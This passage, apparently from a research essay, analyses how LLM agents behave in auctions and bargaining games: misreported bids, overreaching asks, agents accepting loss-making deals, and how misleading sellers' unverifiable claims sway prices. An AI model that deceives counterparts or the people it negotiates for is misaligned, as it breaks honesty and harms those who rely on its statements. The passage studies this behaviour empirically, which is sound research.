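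An agent can misreport its value without trying to gain from it. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a second-price auction 30 times with each of two older Llama models. The winning bidder valued the item at 90. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao describe this as a striking failure of strategyproofness to carry over, but the inaccurate bids look more like imprecision than deception. Llama 3.1 8B's bids erred in both directions and averaged only about 1 below the true value. The highest-value bidder also gained nothing from bidding inaccurately, because it won every time and paid a price that its own bid couldn't affect.

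In the double auctions that Erdogan and colleagues studied, buyers and sellers submit prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the prices are compatible. A seller with a cost of 40 can gain by asking for 60 if the buyer offers 70, but asking for more than the buyer offers loses the sale. When Claude Opus 5.5 agents knew everyone's exact values and costs, they overreached so often that total gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum. For Grok 4.7, they fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. The submitted prices misstated what the traders would accept, but they misled no one because everyone knew the true values and costs.

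### How well do these agents fit the theory?

The victims in McMahan and colleagues' model protect themselves against every outcome they consider possible. In these bargaining games, a trader can always get a payoff of zero by refusing to trade, and it knows its own payoff from any proposed deal. It should therefore never accept a loss, even if it believes every lie it hears. Yet the weakest models in Liang and Xu's experiments accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the strongest.

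Newer models can still make this mistake. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining games, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss in 13 of the 180 negotiations in which it didn't know the other side's exact figure. In 11 of those cases, it wrote in its reasoning that it should refuse. The Qwen3-8B buyers who faced the CISPO-trained seller also lost money on average in the deals they made. False beliefs can't explain these losses, because the victims had all the information they needed to avoid them.

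Stronger models avoid most such errors, but they don't consistently act like either a secure victim, which would ignore unverifiable claims, or a fully trusting one. As an uninformed seller, GPT-5.2 came close to being secure, since removing the messages barely changed the price. As an uninformed buyer, it did better with messages than without them. A fully trusting buyer would usually have done worse, given how misleading the sellers were.

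The agents also do not behave like players in equilibrium. In theory, when two traders are only dividing a fixed gain, the listener has little reason to let unverifiable claims affect the price, but such claims did affect it in several experiments. Liang and Xu's agents took about three rounds to agree, compared with an average of 1.25 in equilibrium, though they still captured 95.4% of the possible gains, not counting any penalty for delay.

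The buyer who estimated the seller's cost as "somewhat above 25" most resembles the people in Crawford's account of cheap talk, who start from what a speaker says and adjust only a little for the possibility of lying. One conversation can't show that language models generally reason this way. A direct test would give the same listener true and false reports about the same seller, hold the seller's offers fixed, and measure how much the listener's offers changed.
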